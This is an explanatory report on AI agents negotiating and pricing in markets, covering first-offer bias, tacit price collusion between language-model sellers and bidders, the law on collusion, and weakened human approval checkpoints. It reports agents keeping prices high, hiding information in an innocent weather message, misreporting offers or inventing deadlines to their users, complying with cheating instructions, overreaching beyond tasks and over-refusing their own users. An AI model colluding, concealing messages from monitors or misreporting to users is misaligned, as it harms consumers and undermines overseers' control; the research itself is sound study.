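The assistants in Microsoft's market also had a weakness that businesses could exploit without lying. They chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but it was smaller in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. In some cases, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal in every trial.

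If the first offer is as good as the rest, the user loses nothing by taking it and saves time. The user is harmed when a better or cheaper business replies a few seconds later. Businesses would then gain more from faster software than from better food, and customers would get worse food or pay more. The percentages measure how strongly assistants favor the first offer, but not how much money users lose as a result.

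The habit could also make deception more profitable. A contractor that instantly sends an attractive but false proposal might get paid before an honest contractor replies, so the assistant never sees the offer that would have raised doubts about the false one.

A marketplace could collect all proposals for a minute and release them together. The order of the list might then matter instead, but this seems a smaller problem for good models. When three identical businesses appeared in search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. Qwen3-4B chose the one listed third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

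### Full advocacy or honesty to both sides

People mainly disagree about bluffs, misleading but legal statements, and whether an assistant should care if the other side gets a fair deal. Hardly anyone defends planting instructions for the other assistant or lying about whether a car has been in a crash, and nearly everyone accepts that an assistant may keep its user's price limit private.

Supporters of full advocacy can argue that an assistant should do anything lawful that its user would do. They can add that the other side has its own assistant, whose job is to be sceptical, and that a user whose assistant may not bluff is likely to do worse against one whose assistant may. Albert Carr made a similar case about people in a 1968 Harvard Business Review article that compared business to poker. He argued that a bluff isn't really a lie when everybody at the table knows that bluffing is part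 of the game.

That argument is weaker for assistants. Someone selling a sofa online may not know that they are negotiating with a program, let alone one that bluffs. The user it represents may not know about the bluffing either, and might have had scruples about doing it in person. A developer's decision to have an assistant bluff can also affect millions of deals, rather than the single deal affected by a human negotiator's decision.

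Honesty could also benefit both users. If sellers knew that an assistant never lied about limits, they could treat its word as proof, which could have saved the $60 sale of the desk. But a rule against assistants lying helps only to the extent that users tell them their true limits.

### What lawyers and agents owe the other side

Human representatives have long worked under rules about deception. The law of agency generally requires an agent to be loyal to the principal, follow lawful instructions and keep confidences, but it doesn't excuse fraud. An agent who lies to a third party can be personally liable, and so can the principal.

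The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most US states base their own, forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. The official comment on that rule allows some bluffing because, by convention, people don't ordinarily treat a party's estimate of value or its intentions about an acceptable settlement as statements of material fact. A lawyer may therefore say that a client won't take less than $14,000 when the client would. But according to a 2006 opinion from the association, an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee when the lawyer knows it would cost $20.

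Estate agents are a closer comparison because they sell to the public. The code of ethics of the US National Association of Realtors requires members to put the client's interests first, but also to treat all parties honestly and not to conceal relevant facts about a property. A seller's agent can therefore withhold the lowest price the seller would accept, but can't conceal a roof leak that the agent knows about.

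None of these rules requires a representative to get the other side a fair price. They also rely on penalties that don't transfer well to software. A dishonest lawyer can lose a licence and a reputation, but an assistant has neither, so the penalty has to fall on its user or developer. However, an assistant leaves a complete record of what it wrote, which a court or marketplace could use to find a lie about the car's history. The court or marketplace would also need the user's private instructions to identify a bluff.

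### What AI companies have decided

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation but not represent that party's interests. Claude should also basically never lie to anyone it deals with, which rules out even the bluffs that the American Bar Association allows lawyers. It may still decline to reveal a negotiating limit.

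The February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, was less specific about counterparts. Its rule against lying concerned misleading the user. It did address planted instructions: by default, instructions inside quoted text, files and tool results had no authority. Such documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, and the models don't always comply.

Anthropic apparently considers the question of loyalty unsettled. In October 2026, news outlets in several countries reported that it was asking law firms for advice. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026) and Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) both credit the same Financial Times article, which cited two people familiar with the company's thinking, so they do not independently confirm the report. According to 凤凰网, the company wanted to learn how lawyers serve a client while also considering whether the outcome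 is fair, and it wanted agents to be sceptical of their counterparts without becoming paranoid. Li and Shi's results suggest why that balance matters, since the most guarded models often refused their own users.

An assistant's concern for fairness can leave its user worse off, as it did in Anthropic's book exchange. Agents told to be ruthless did slightly better for their users. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that their users had ranked lower so that everybody would get one. Many employees would probably approve of this among colleagues, but fewer would if the assistant were negotiating their salary.

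The agents also had a limited idea of how much their users valued what they were giving up. Anthropic reports that after a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An assistant that gives way out of fairness could easily misjudge how much its user minds. It could ask first, though that would interrupt the user, or the user could say in advance how generous to be.

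## Price collusion between agents

Cooperation between assistants can also harm people outside the arrangement. Suppose a town has one bicycle buyer and two sellers, each willing to accept $30. If the sellers' assistants compete, the price falls close to $30. If both hold out for $80, the buyer pays about $50 more, even though neither assistant has lied to or threatened anyone.

In economics, sellers collude when they reward each other's restraint and punish price cuts to keep the price supracompetitive, meaning above the level that independent competition would produce. Competition law uses a narrower test, under which rivals must have reached an agreement or had some contact that served the same purpose. A high price alone doesn't prove either. Two sellers who watch each other and separately decide not to undercut are colluding tacitly in the economic sense, but have probably broken no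 law. Hammond and colleagues' term "unwanted cooperation" is broader than both meanings.

### Why high prices can last without an agreement

Say two shops sell the same phone charger. At a high price, each makes a profit of $50 a week. If one shop charges slightly less, it takes all the customers and makes about $100 that week. The other shop then cuts its price to cost and keeps it there, so neither makes a profit afterwards.

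Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a shop values later profit. Let δ be the value today of one dollar of next week's profit. A shop that keeps to the high price earns

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ).

A shop that undercuts earns 100 once. The high price can last if 50/(1 − δ) is at least 100, so δ must be at least 1/2, meaning that next week's profit counts at least half as much as this week's.

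The value of δ depends on interest rates and on the chance that the two shops will still be competing next week. For established shops it is close to 1. The threat of a price war is also believable, because if one shop sells at cost, the other can't do better than match it. It would get no customers if it charged more and would lose money if it charged less.

Collusion is harder with more sellers. With n shops, each gets only 100/n from the high price but could still take the whole 100 by undercutting, so δ has to be at least 1 − 1/n. That is about 0.67 for three shops and 0.9 for ten. Slow reactions also make collusion harder. If the undercutting shop keeps all the customers for two weeks before its rival responds, the threshold for two shops rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes removes most of this delay, and therefore most of the reward for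 cutting prices.

The calculations show only that a high price could last. Selling at cost is also an equilibrium, as are many prices in between. Human sellers often settle on a price by talking to each other, which is how cartels get caught. The worry is that AI agents might settle on a high price without talking.

### Learning programs and petrol stations

The best-known early evidence is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). These economists simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each price will earn in each situation. They measured the result with an index:

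(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 if the firms earn what they would under competition, and 1 if they earn what a single owner of both would. Pairs of programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9. The programs also punished price cuts, although nobody had programmed them to. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price as well, and both then returned to high prices over several periods.

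The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods of practice to learn to collude, which would take centuries for a shop that changed its prices once a day. Rivals could also exploit such programs easily, so critics doubted that the result mattered outside simulations.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that pricing software weakened competition between German petrol stations. The researchers had no list of stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour that were typical of it. Profit margins rose after adoption at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without any. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted. If the software simply helped stations find better prices, those without competitors should have gained too, so the pattern suggests weaker competition.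 The evidence is indirect because adoption had to be inferred, and it predates pricing by language models.

### Language models in a market with two sellers

Language models don't need such practice because they already have general knowledge about business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests whether these models also keep prices high. The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, adds a newer model.

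Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units in each period, and the second's sales follow the same formula. A lower price attracts customers from the rival, but not all of them, because the products differ a little. The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. Under competition each seller would charge about $1.47, sell about 47 units and earn $22.29. A single owner of both would charge about $1.92, sell about 36 units of each product and earn $33.75 on each.

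Undercutting is less tempting here than in the charger example. If both sellers charge $1.92, one can gain the most by cutting its price to about $1.66, which raises its profit to about $41 for one period. If competition then permanently lowers its profit to $22.29, undercutting is profitable only if the seller values next period's profit at less than 39% of this period's. Patient sellers could therefore sustain the monopoly price.

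Each experiment ran for 300 periods. In every period, each agent received the prices of both sellers over the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. It then set a price. The agents didn't know the demand formula or that their rival was a program, and could communicate only through their prices. Their main instruction was to maximise the user's profit in the long run.

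Fish and colleagues first tested GPT-4 in 21 runs with each of two versions of the instructions, which differed in only a few lines. One version repeated that profit was important and told the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged some risky experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor typically leads to more sales.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The version that stressed profitability led to clearly higher prices than the other, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to those of a monopoly. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods for some of the other experiments.

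| Sellers | Average price | Average profit per seller | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, in theory | $1.47 | $22.29 | 0 |
| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | $1.69 | $28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, same reminder, told to prefer earlier profit | $1.69 | $28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, told not to undermine profitability | $1.79 | $27.19 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly, in theory | $1.92 | $33.75 | 1 |

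The tendency has persisted in GPT-5.2, a much more capable model released two years after the first experiments. When it set prices, customers paid about 22% more than they would have under competition. A follow-up by some of the same researchers also found the tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

### Why a few harmless words matter

A shop owner could easily write either version of the instructions without meaning to collude. The reminder about lower prices added no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents that hadn't received it whether charging less than a competitor typically sells more, the agents answered yes all 20 times. The difference seems to come from what the instructions emphasise, which makes it hard for a regulator to write a list of forbidden phrases.

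Asking the model is not much help in predicting whether it will collude. In 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and it said no. That answer may have been right about explicit agreements, but their experiments involved none.

When the two sellers used different versions, both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the reminder charged less and earned more than its rival. A seller could therefore profit by switching to instructions that encourage undercutting, and if enough sellers did so, prices would fall. They might not fall to the competitive level, because two agents with the reminder still charged well above it.

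Preferring earlier profit should weaken collusion, because punishment comes later, but adding this preference to the instructions hardly changed the price. Agents given the addition wrote about price wars 1.7 times as often as agents given only the reminder. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, drew more attention to it. The instructions also didn't specify how much less later profit was worth, so an agent could follow them and still value the future enough to sustain high prices.

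### Fear of a price war

The agents may have kept prices high to avoid a price war. Of 88,419 sentences about plans in their notes, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Agents told not to undermine profitability wrote more of these sentences.

A model's stated reasons can be misleading, so an agent's notes don't prove what caused its prices. Fish and colleagues therefore went back to early points in finished runs, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and asked for a new price. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by about four cents on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, which may explain part of the change but can't by itself explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite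 effects.

The effect is modest, since GPT-4's prices were more than 20 cents above the competitive level even with the reminder. Direct evidence of punishment is also modest. When one seller's price was ten cents lower in one period, its rival's price in the next period was about one cent lower among agents told not to undermine profitability, and about a fifth of a cent lower among agents given the reminder. Each agent also tended to stay near its own previous price, so a reaction could last for several periods. These patterns are consistent with a mild form of the rewards and punishments that economists associate with collusion.

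Some of the high prices may be mistakes. A price above the monopoly level hurts customers without helping the sellers, so no well-run cartel would choose it. GPT-5.2's average profit also looks too low for its average price. If both sellers had always charged $1.79, each would have earned about $32.50, so their prices must have varied widely between runs, periods or sellers. But GPT-4 priced well when it had no rival, making 99% of the best possible profit nearly all the time after the first 100 periods.

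Customers pay too much whether agents keep prices high by mistake or as a strategy, but the cause affects what will happen as models improve. Better models should correct mistakes, but a capable agent has no incentive to give up profitable collusion. Fish and colleagues cite research which found that human managers with stronger cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while the others favoured undercutting and started more price wars.

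### Dividing up the market

Sellers can also avoid competing by selling different products. Suppose two cafés both sell coffee and cakes. Each earns $10 a day from each product when they compete, but $30 from a product that it alone sells. If one drops cakes and the other drops coffee, each earns $30 a day instead of $20. Checking for matching prices would not reveal this arrangement, because the cafés no longer sell any of the same products.

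In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) tested language-model agents in simulated markets with more than one product. The agents came to dominate different products without being told to collude. Fish and colleagues cite research in which Q-learning programs divided up the items in simulated auctions in a similar way.

Specialising can be harmless. A café that makes coffee more cheaply would sell more coffee in a competitive market too. Specialising is harmful when a seller stays out of a market it could profitably enter because it expects its rival to do the same in return. Sales figures alone may not distinguish the two cases.

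### Agents that can write to each other

The agents in these pricing experiments could not propose prices to rivals, but assistants that use email can. The company Andon Labs tests this kind of situation in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Fish and colleagues report that the models in an Andon Labs experiment published in 2026 had other means of communication and used them to collude. The researchers suggest that collusion could therefore be worse in real markets than in their own tests.

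The main difficulty of tacit collusion is settling on one of the many prices that sellers could sustain. Agents that can message each other avoid this difficulty by agreeing on a price, but each could still gain by undercutting the other, so they still need to detect and punish undercutting.

Messages between agents leave a record, which should make collusion easier to prove unless the agents disguise what they are doing. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes an experiment in which agents were instructed not to share sensitive information directly and learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. Nobody has documented this among pricing agents in a real market.

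### Testing ways to lower prices

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the two-seller experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and then tried three remedies. Computing cost about $100 in total.

Without any remedy, the wording of the prompt again affected prices. Average prices were above the competitive level in 16 of 21 runs with the instruction not to undermine profitability, but in only 6 of 21 with the reminder that lower prices sell more. The average price exceeded the monopoly price in only one run, and across the runs with the reminder it was below the competitive level. How much agents overcharge depends on the model as well as on the wording.

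The first remedy, a warning added to the agents' instructions, lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. A warning is easy to add, but a regulator would have to rely on every shop to include it, and a shop that benefits from high prices has little reason to do so.

The second remedy reduced a seller's profit by the damages it could expect to pay for overcharging. Suppose a shop overcharges its customers by $100, and a court would make it pay three times that amount if it were caught. If the chance of being caught is one in four, the expected damages are $75, so overcharging is still profitable. It becomes unprofitable once the chance is above one in three. In Garra's experiment, expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level for agents told not to undermine profitability and left no significant difference between the two versions of the instructions.

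The idea comes from the economist Joseph Harrington's model of cartels. In that model, a fixed fine doesn't affect the price a cartel eventually settles on, because the fine is the same however much the cartel overcharges. Damages that grow with the overcharge do lower the price. Such damages would be harder to apply in practice than in a simulation, because a court has to estimate the competitive price from evidence about costs and demand, while the simulation's designer can calculate it exactly.

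The third remedy, a new seller that entered the market and priced at random, worked best. With either version of the instructions, the original sellers' prices fell below what profit-seeking sellers should charge in a market with such an entrant. The lower prices help customers in the short run, but they may partly reflect the agents' confusion. A real entrant would also need to make a profit to stay in business.

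### Would it happen in a bigger market?

Sceptics can reasonably object that these markets are far simpler than real ones, with two sellers, one product each, constant costs and prices that everybody can see. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is greatly simplified and that they tested only one length of experiment.

Prices stayed above competitive levels in less simplified tests, where demand varied randomly from period to period or one seller's product was better than the other's. However, the variation was small and there were still only two sellers.

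Having more sellers seems to reduce collusion. In the 2020 experiments with Q-learning, two sellers earned 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, three earned 64%, and four still earned 56%. The CMA also cites Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), who found that having more agents, and more varied ones, can reduce the risk of collusion. Garra's result with a random entrant suggests that newcomers may have a similar effect.

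Many local markets are small, however. A town may have two petrol stations or three removal firms, and the German study found its effect in markets like these. Data on large firms are harder to interpret. A 2026 study cited by Fish and colleagues found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing than at other firms, but a firm's markup can also grow without collusion if its software is better at finding what customers will pay.

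The CMA concludes that researchers have not reached a consensus. Tacit collusion by language models is well established in the laboratory, at least between two sellers. No comparable field study has examined shops that let language models set their prices, although some companies have begun letting them. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

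### What the law forbids

In the UK, the Competition Act 1998 prohibits businesses from making agreements or engaging in "concerted practices" (coordination that falls short of an agreement) that restrict competition. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) distinguishes four ways pricing software could be involved.

| Situation | Example | Position in UK law |
|---|---|---|
| Classic collusion | Two shops agree not to undercut each other and use software to carry it out | Illegal |
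| Hub and spoke | Rivals pass confidential data to one pricing service, which uses it to advise them all | Can be illegal even if the rivals never speak |
| Predictable software | Each shop's program follows price rises and punishes cuts | Illegal if it amounts to an agreement or concerted practice |
| Autonomous AI | Agents told to maximise profit learn to keep prices high | Hardest to fit, since there may be no human intention to collude |

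Authorities have already punished price collusion in which people made the agreement and software carried it out. The UK fined Trod, an online seller of posters, £163,371 for agreeing with a competitor not to undercut each other on Amazon. In the United States, David Topkins paid a $20,000 fine in a similar case, according to the law firm Bristows.

The UK authority is now investigating the second situation. In March 2026 it opened a case on whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a data tool owned by CoStar. TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* describes the allegations. Early in the case, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the authority had not decided whether there was enough evidence for formal charges.

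The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments would fall into the last two situations. Purely parallel pricing isn't illegal in itself, and Lexgo's *Agentic AI the next antitrust frontier* notes that authorities have long struggled to distinguish it from illegal signalling. Firms were already free to price in parallel before AI, and the usual justification is that a court can't sensibly order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices. But customers would lose more from this if software made tacit collusion common.

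After a market investigation, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can sometimes impose remedies for coordination without proving that the businesses had reached any understanding. This allows it to deal with high prices that nobody intended.

A firm can't count on blaming its software for collusion. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said, "'The model did it' is not compliance". The CMA advises businesses to keep confidential information away from rivals and shared pricing tools, to test how an agent responds to differently worded instructions, and to consider an explicit rule against collusion. UK businesses that break competition law can be fined up to 10% of their annual turnover. The CMA also offers up to £250,000 for information about a cartel, including one run by algorithms.

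Regulators have since turned to personal agents. In March 2026, four UK regulators, including the competition authority, published a paper listing algorithmic collusion among the risks of AI agents, and they agreed that existing rules cover most such agents (Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*). In October they issued a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which explains how existing law applies to personal agents and how the regulators plan to work together as more people use them.

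### When sellers' agents face shoppers

Collusion between shops' pricing agents is the clearest danger to ordinary people, because shops face the same competitors every day and can see each other's prices. A shopper's assistant can compare every shop in seconds, but this doesn't help if all the shops charge too much.

Bargaining may help more, because tacit collusion depends on sellers noticing when somebody undercuts them, and other sellers can't easily see a discount that two assistants agree on in private. A shop can keep its public price at $80 and offer one customer $60 without its competitors retaliating. Shops that let their agents haggle could therefore find it harder to keep prices up, unless they share a pricing service that records every deal.

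*AI agents*, the French Autorité de la concurrence's summary of its July 2026 opinion, reports that companies and other interested parties consulted by the authority warned that algorithmic collusion could arise in online shopping if agents became able to take part in price negotiations. Negotiation could make collusion more or less likely, because it gives agents more opportunities to exchange information but also hides individual prices, which weakens tacit collusion. The authority did not propose a new law on coordination. It recommended applying existing rules fully and watching developments closely, and noted that purchases through agents were not yet available in France.

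Private sellers are less likely to collude tacitly. The two people selling bicycles will each leave the market after one sale, so neither can punish the other later, and each does better by undercutting. But if each assistant could bind itself to ask $80 as long as the other did the same, the agreement would hold even for a single sale. The same kind of commitment that could prevent a clash between Rita's and Robert's assistants could also help sellers collude against a buyer.

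### When buyers' assistants act together

Buyers can collude too. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid, so competition should have pushed both bids up to the item's full value. The researchers again tested two versions of the instructions, with 12 runs each. One version mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other mentioned that higher bids win more often.

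For an item worth $100, with the version about lower payments, each bidder earned an average of $11.50 per auction and the seller received about $77. With the other version, each bidder earned about $0.60 and the seller received almost $99, so changing a single phrase shifted more than $20 per item from the seller to the bidders.

Assistants that bid for concert tickets or used cars could start to collude in the same way if they kept meeting. Some joint buying is harmless. If 20 neighbours' assistants order heating oil together, the supplier makes one trip instead of 20 and may gladly give them a discount. Joint buying does harm when buyers who would have competed hold back so that the seller, who may be another private person, gets less.

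The law may treat such buyers differently from shops. The UK prohibition covers agreements between businesses, and a private person buying a bicycle usually doesn't count as a business. The company that provides the assistants does, so it would be the more likely target if its product coordinated the bids.

### One provider for many users

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together accounted for more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). If four competing sellers each use an agent from one of these three companies, at least two of the sellers share a provider.

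When rival sellers share a provider, prices could rise in two ways. The provider might combine the sellers' confidential data and use it to advise all of them, which is the hub-and-spoke situation that the law can deal with. Or the provider might share no data, but its model might generally tend to avoid price wars. Every seller that used the model would then get similar advice, without any contact between them for an investigator to find.

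The second route could involve people who have never thought about pricing strategy. Fish and colleagues note that China's largest second-hand marketplace, Alibaba's Xianyu, has adopted a generative AI pricing tool. If such a tool suggested prices 5% too high to thousands of people selling similar phones, buyers would have few cheaper offers. Sellers could still ignore the suggestion, and someone in a hurry to sell probably would.

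A shared provider also makes the problem easier to fix. If the provider found that its agents tended to keep prices high, it could correct this for all its users at once. Otherwise, an authority would have to investigate thousands of sellers. But the provider would first have to test its agents against each other, because an agent that prices sensibly on its own may still keep prices high when it competes with a copy of itself.

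## Loss of human checkpoints

A price-fixing agreement between shopkeepers can collapse because one of them refuses to take part or reports the others. If AI assistants set the prices, the assistants may collude without the shopkeepers ever knowing, so no shopkeeper has the chance to refuse. This removes a human checkpoint, a point at which a person would see a pending step and could question, change or stop it.

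Two people haggling over the bicycle in person pass such a point at every offer. There, either of them can:

- catch an error, for example when the buyer notices that he is about to pay $550 instead of $55;
- apply a preference that nobody wrote down, such as the buyer's dislike of orange bicycles;
- relent or refuse, as when the seller lets a student with little money have the bicycle for less, or won't sell to somebody who has been rude to her;
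- become answerable, since a buyer who agreed to a price can't later say he knew nothing about it.

An assistant can do some of the checking that a person would do, and it can compare a price with a limit more reliably than a tired person. But it has no money of its own and nobody can sue it, so it can't be held accountable for the result.

### What changes when both sides use assistants

Suppose a diner's assistant asks a restaurant for a table for 40 instead of 4. The diner would notice the mistake half the time if she saw the request before it was sent, and a receptionist would independently question it half the time. The mistaken booking goes through 25% of the time if both people check it, 50% if only one does, and always if neither does. Replacing the second person with an assistant therefore adds twice as many mistaken bookings as replacing the first.

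A receptionist may catch a mistaken booking without any effort from the diner, but the diner can't rely on this check. It works best for mistakes that also hurt the other party. A restaurant has good reason not to hold 40 seats for four people, but a seller who is offered $550 for a $55 bicycle may keep quiet.

A person dealing with someone else's assistant can also object on their own behalf. A tenant who receives a demand for a late fee from her landlord's assistant can explain that she was in hospital and ask to speak to the landlord. If her own assistant receives the demand, confirms that the lease allows the fee and pays it, neither she nor the landlord gets to consider an exception.

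People may often give up their own check on a decision without the other side knowing. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants in social games handed 41% of their decisions to a language model when the other player couldn't tell.

The worry about lost checkpoints combines three claims:

1. People's review stops some bad outcomes.
2. Assistants on both sides remove that review or act too fast for it.
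3. The approval that remains is often a formality.

If people approve nearly everything without looking, removing the approval step does little harm. The loss of human checkpoints is a serious worry only if people review well under some conditions and assistants remove those conditions.

### What people catch

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent tried to take 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven about 60% of the time and let through 94% of the actions the day's tasks required.

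People therefore caught a good share of the overreach, but far from all of it. Some of the overreach was fairly harmless. For example, 88% of participants asked about every action approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many real users would probably welcome. Participants weren't risking their own money, which may have made them less careful.

Keeping a person involved helps little if that person is passive. In Pan and colleagues' simulated negotiations, the benefit of having a user disappeared when the user gave only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you". The user also couldn't see the messages between the two agents and had to trust their own agent's account. In 14.3% of games, agents misbehaved towards the user they represented, for instance by misreporting the other side's offer or inventing a deadline. A user who relies on a false account can't properly check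 a deal before approving it.

### The second snowboard

In Project Deal, the staff marketplace where agents traded without consulting anyone, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

No rule prevented Claude from buying a man a snowboard he already owned. The agent had money to spend, the snowboard was for sale, and a short interview had evidently not brought up the one he had. Anthropic remarked that a person probably wouldn't have bought it twice, but also found it uncanny how accurately Claude had guessed his taste. The purchase was excellent when judged by how well it matched his preferences.

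Asking the buyer "Buy this snowboard?" would probably have been enough, because he would have recognised it at a glance. A check by the seller would have been much less useful, since a seller has no particular reason to know what a buyer owns. The case therefore supports keeping the user's own checkpoint, but provides little evidence about how much a checkpoint for the other party adds.

An assistant with access to his photographs and past orders might have spotted the duplicate too. But he would have had to show it more of his private life, and the next missing fact, such as a knee that has started to hurt, might not be in any file. The harm here was small because the company supplied the budget. Anthropic added in a footnote that the experiment's setup did not reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed.

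### Delegating what one wouldn't do oneself

People also use checkpoints to stop themselves from acting dishonestly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants observed ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report them.

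| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By telling a machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, more people cheated when they had to spell out the lie less precisely. An instruction like "get me the best price you can" is somewhat similar, since it sets a goal without saying whether to lie. But when participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, as people do with assistants, only about a quarter of the instructions asked for any cheating. The experiments also found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked human agents.

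The larger difference was in compliance, since about half of the human agents refused when told to cheat fully, although they earned more by obeying, while the language models overwhelmingly complied. A human go-between is thus also a checkpoint, and replacing one with software can remove someone who would have refused. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective remedy was a strongly worded ban on the specific form of cheating, but developers would struggle to write such a ban for every task in advance.

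Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites work in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person. Delegation seems to act as a commitment, because people who have fixed their agent's behaviour can't change course in anger halfway through. But this would also prevent the landlord from relenting. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a similar benefit from delegation in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Most participants would still rather have played themselves, possibly because some gained much more than others.

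### How much of a check approval is

The best data on approval habits come from coding agents, whose users have dealt with permission prompts the longest. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

These experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. That works when the user is in front of the screen, but less well when the assistant is negotiating while the user is at work.

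Where permission prompts remain, people nearly always approve them. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably routine, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a controlled test, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a session, and only 13.6% blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

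The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing prompts with the automated check. In October it announced that most of its Claude apps would make the same change. Still, independent research describes the same fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 80 of the 290 reports it analysed, users had switched approval off, accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust, which matters if a product uses past approvals to decide what it may do next.

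The same Claude Code users who rejected 3% of permission requests rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. A plan describes a result in ordinary words, so people can tell whether they want it. This suggests that assistants negotiating for users should ask them to approve the finished deal rather than each message.

The information in the prompt also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and asks permission to send it to the auditor. The request looks fine on its own because the recipient is on the approved list and the file name is ordinary.

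| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

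Better information more than halved the unsafe approvals, though the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Harm can accumulate in the same way when an assistant deals with a counterpart. An assistant selling furniture for its user might tell a stranger her address, later her working hours, and later that she lives alone. She might approve each message on its own but object strongly to the stranger knowing all three facts.

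### Keeping the benefit and the check

Approving every offer takes a user little time, but waiting for each approval can delay the negotiation. Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on all 18 approvals, about eight seconds each. However, a counterpart's assistant may get no answer until the user next looks at a phone. In Microsoft's simulated market, where the first proposal usually won, a business whose agent stopped to ask its owner would have lost most of its customers.

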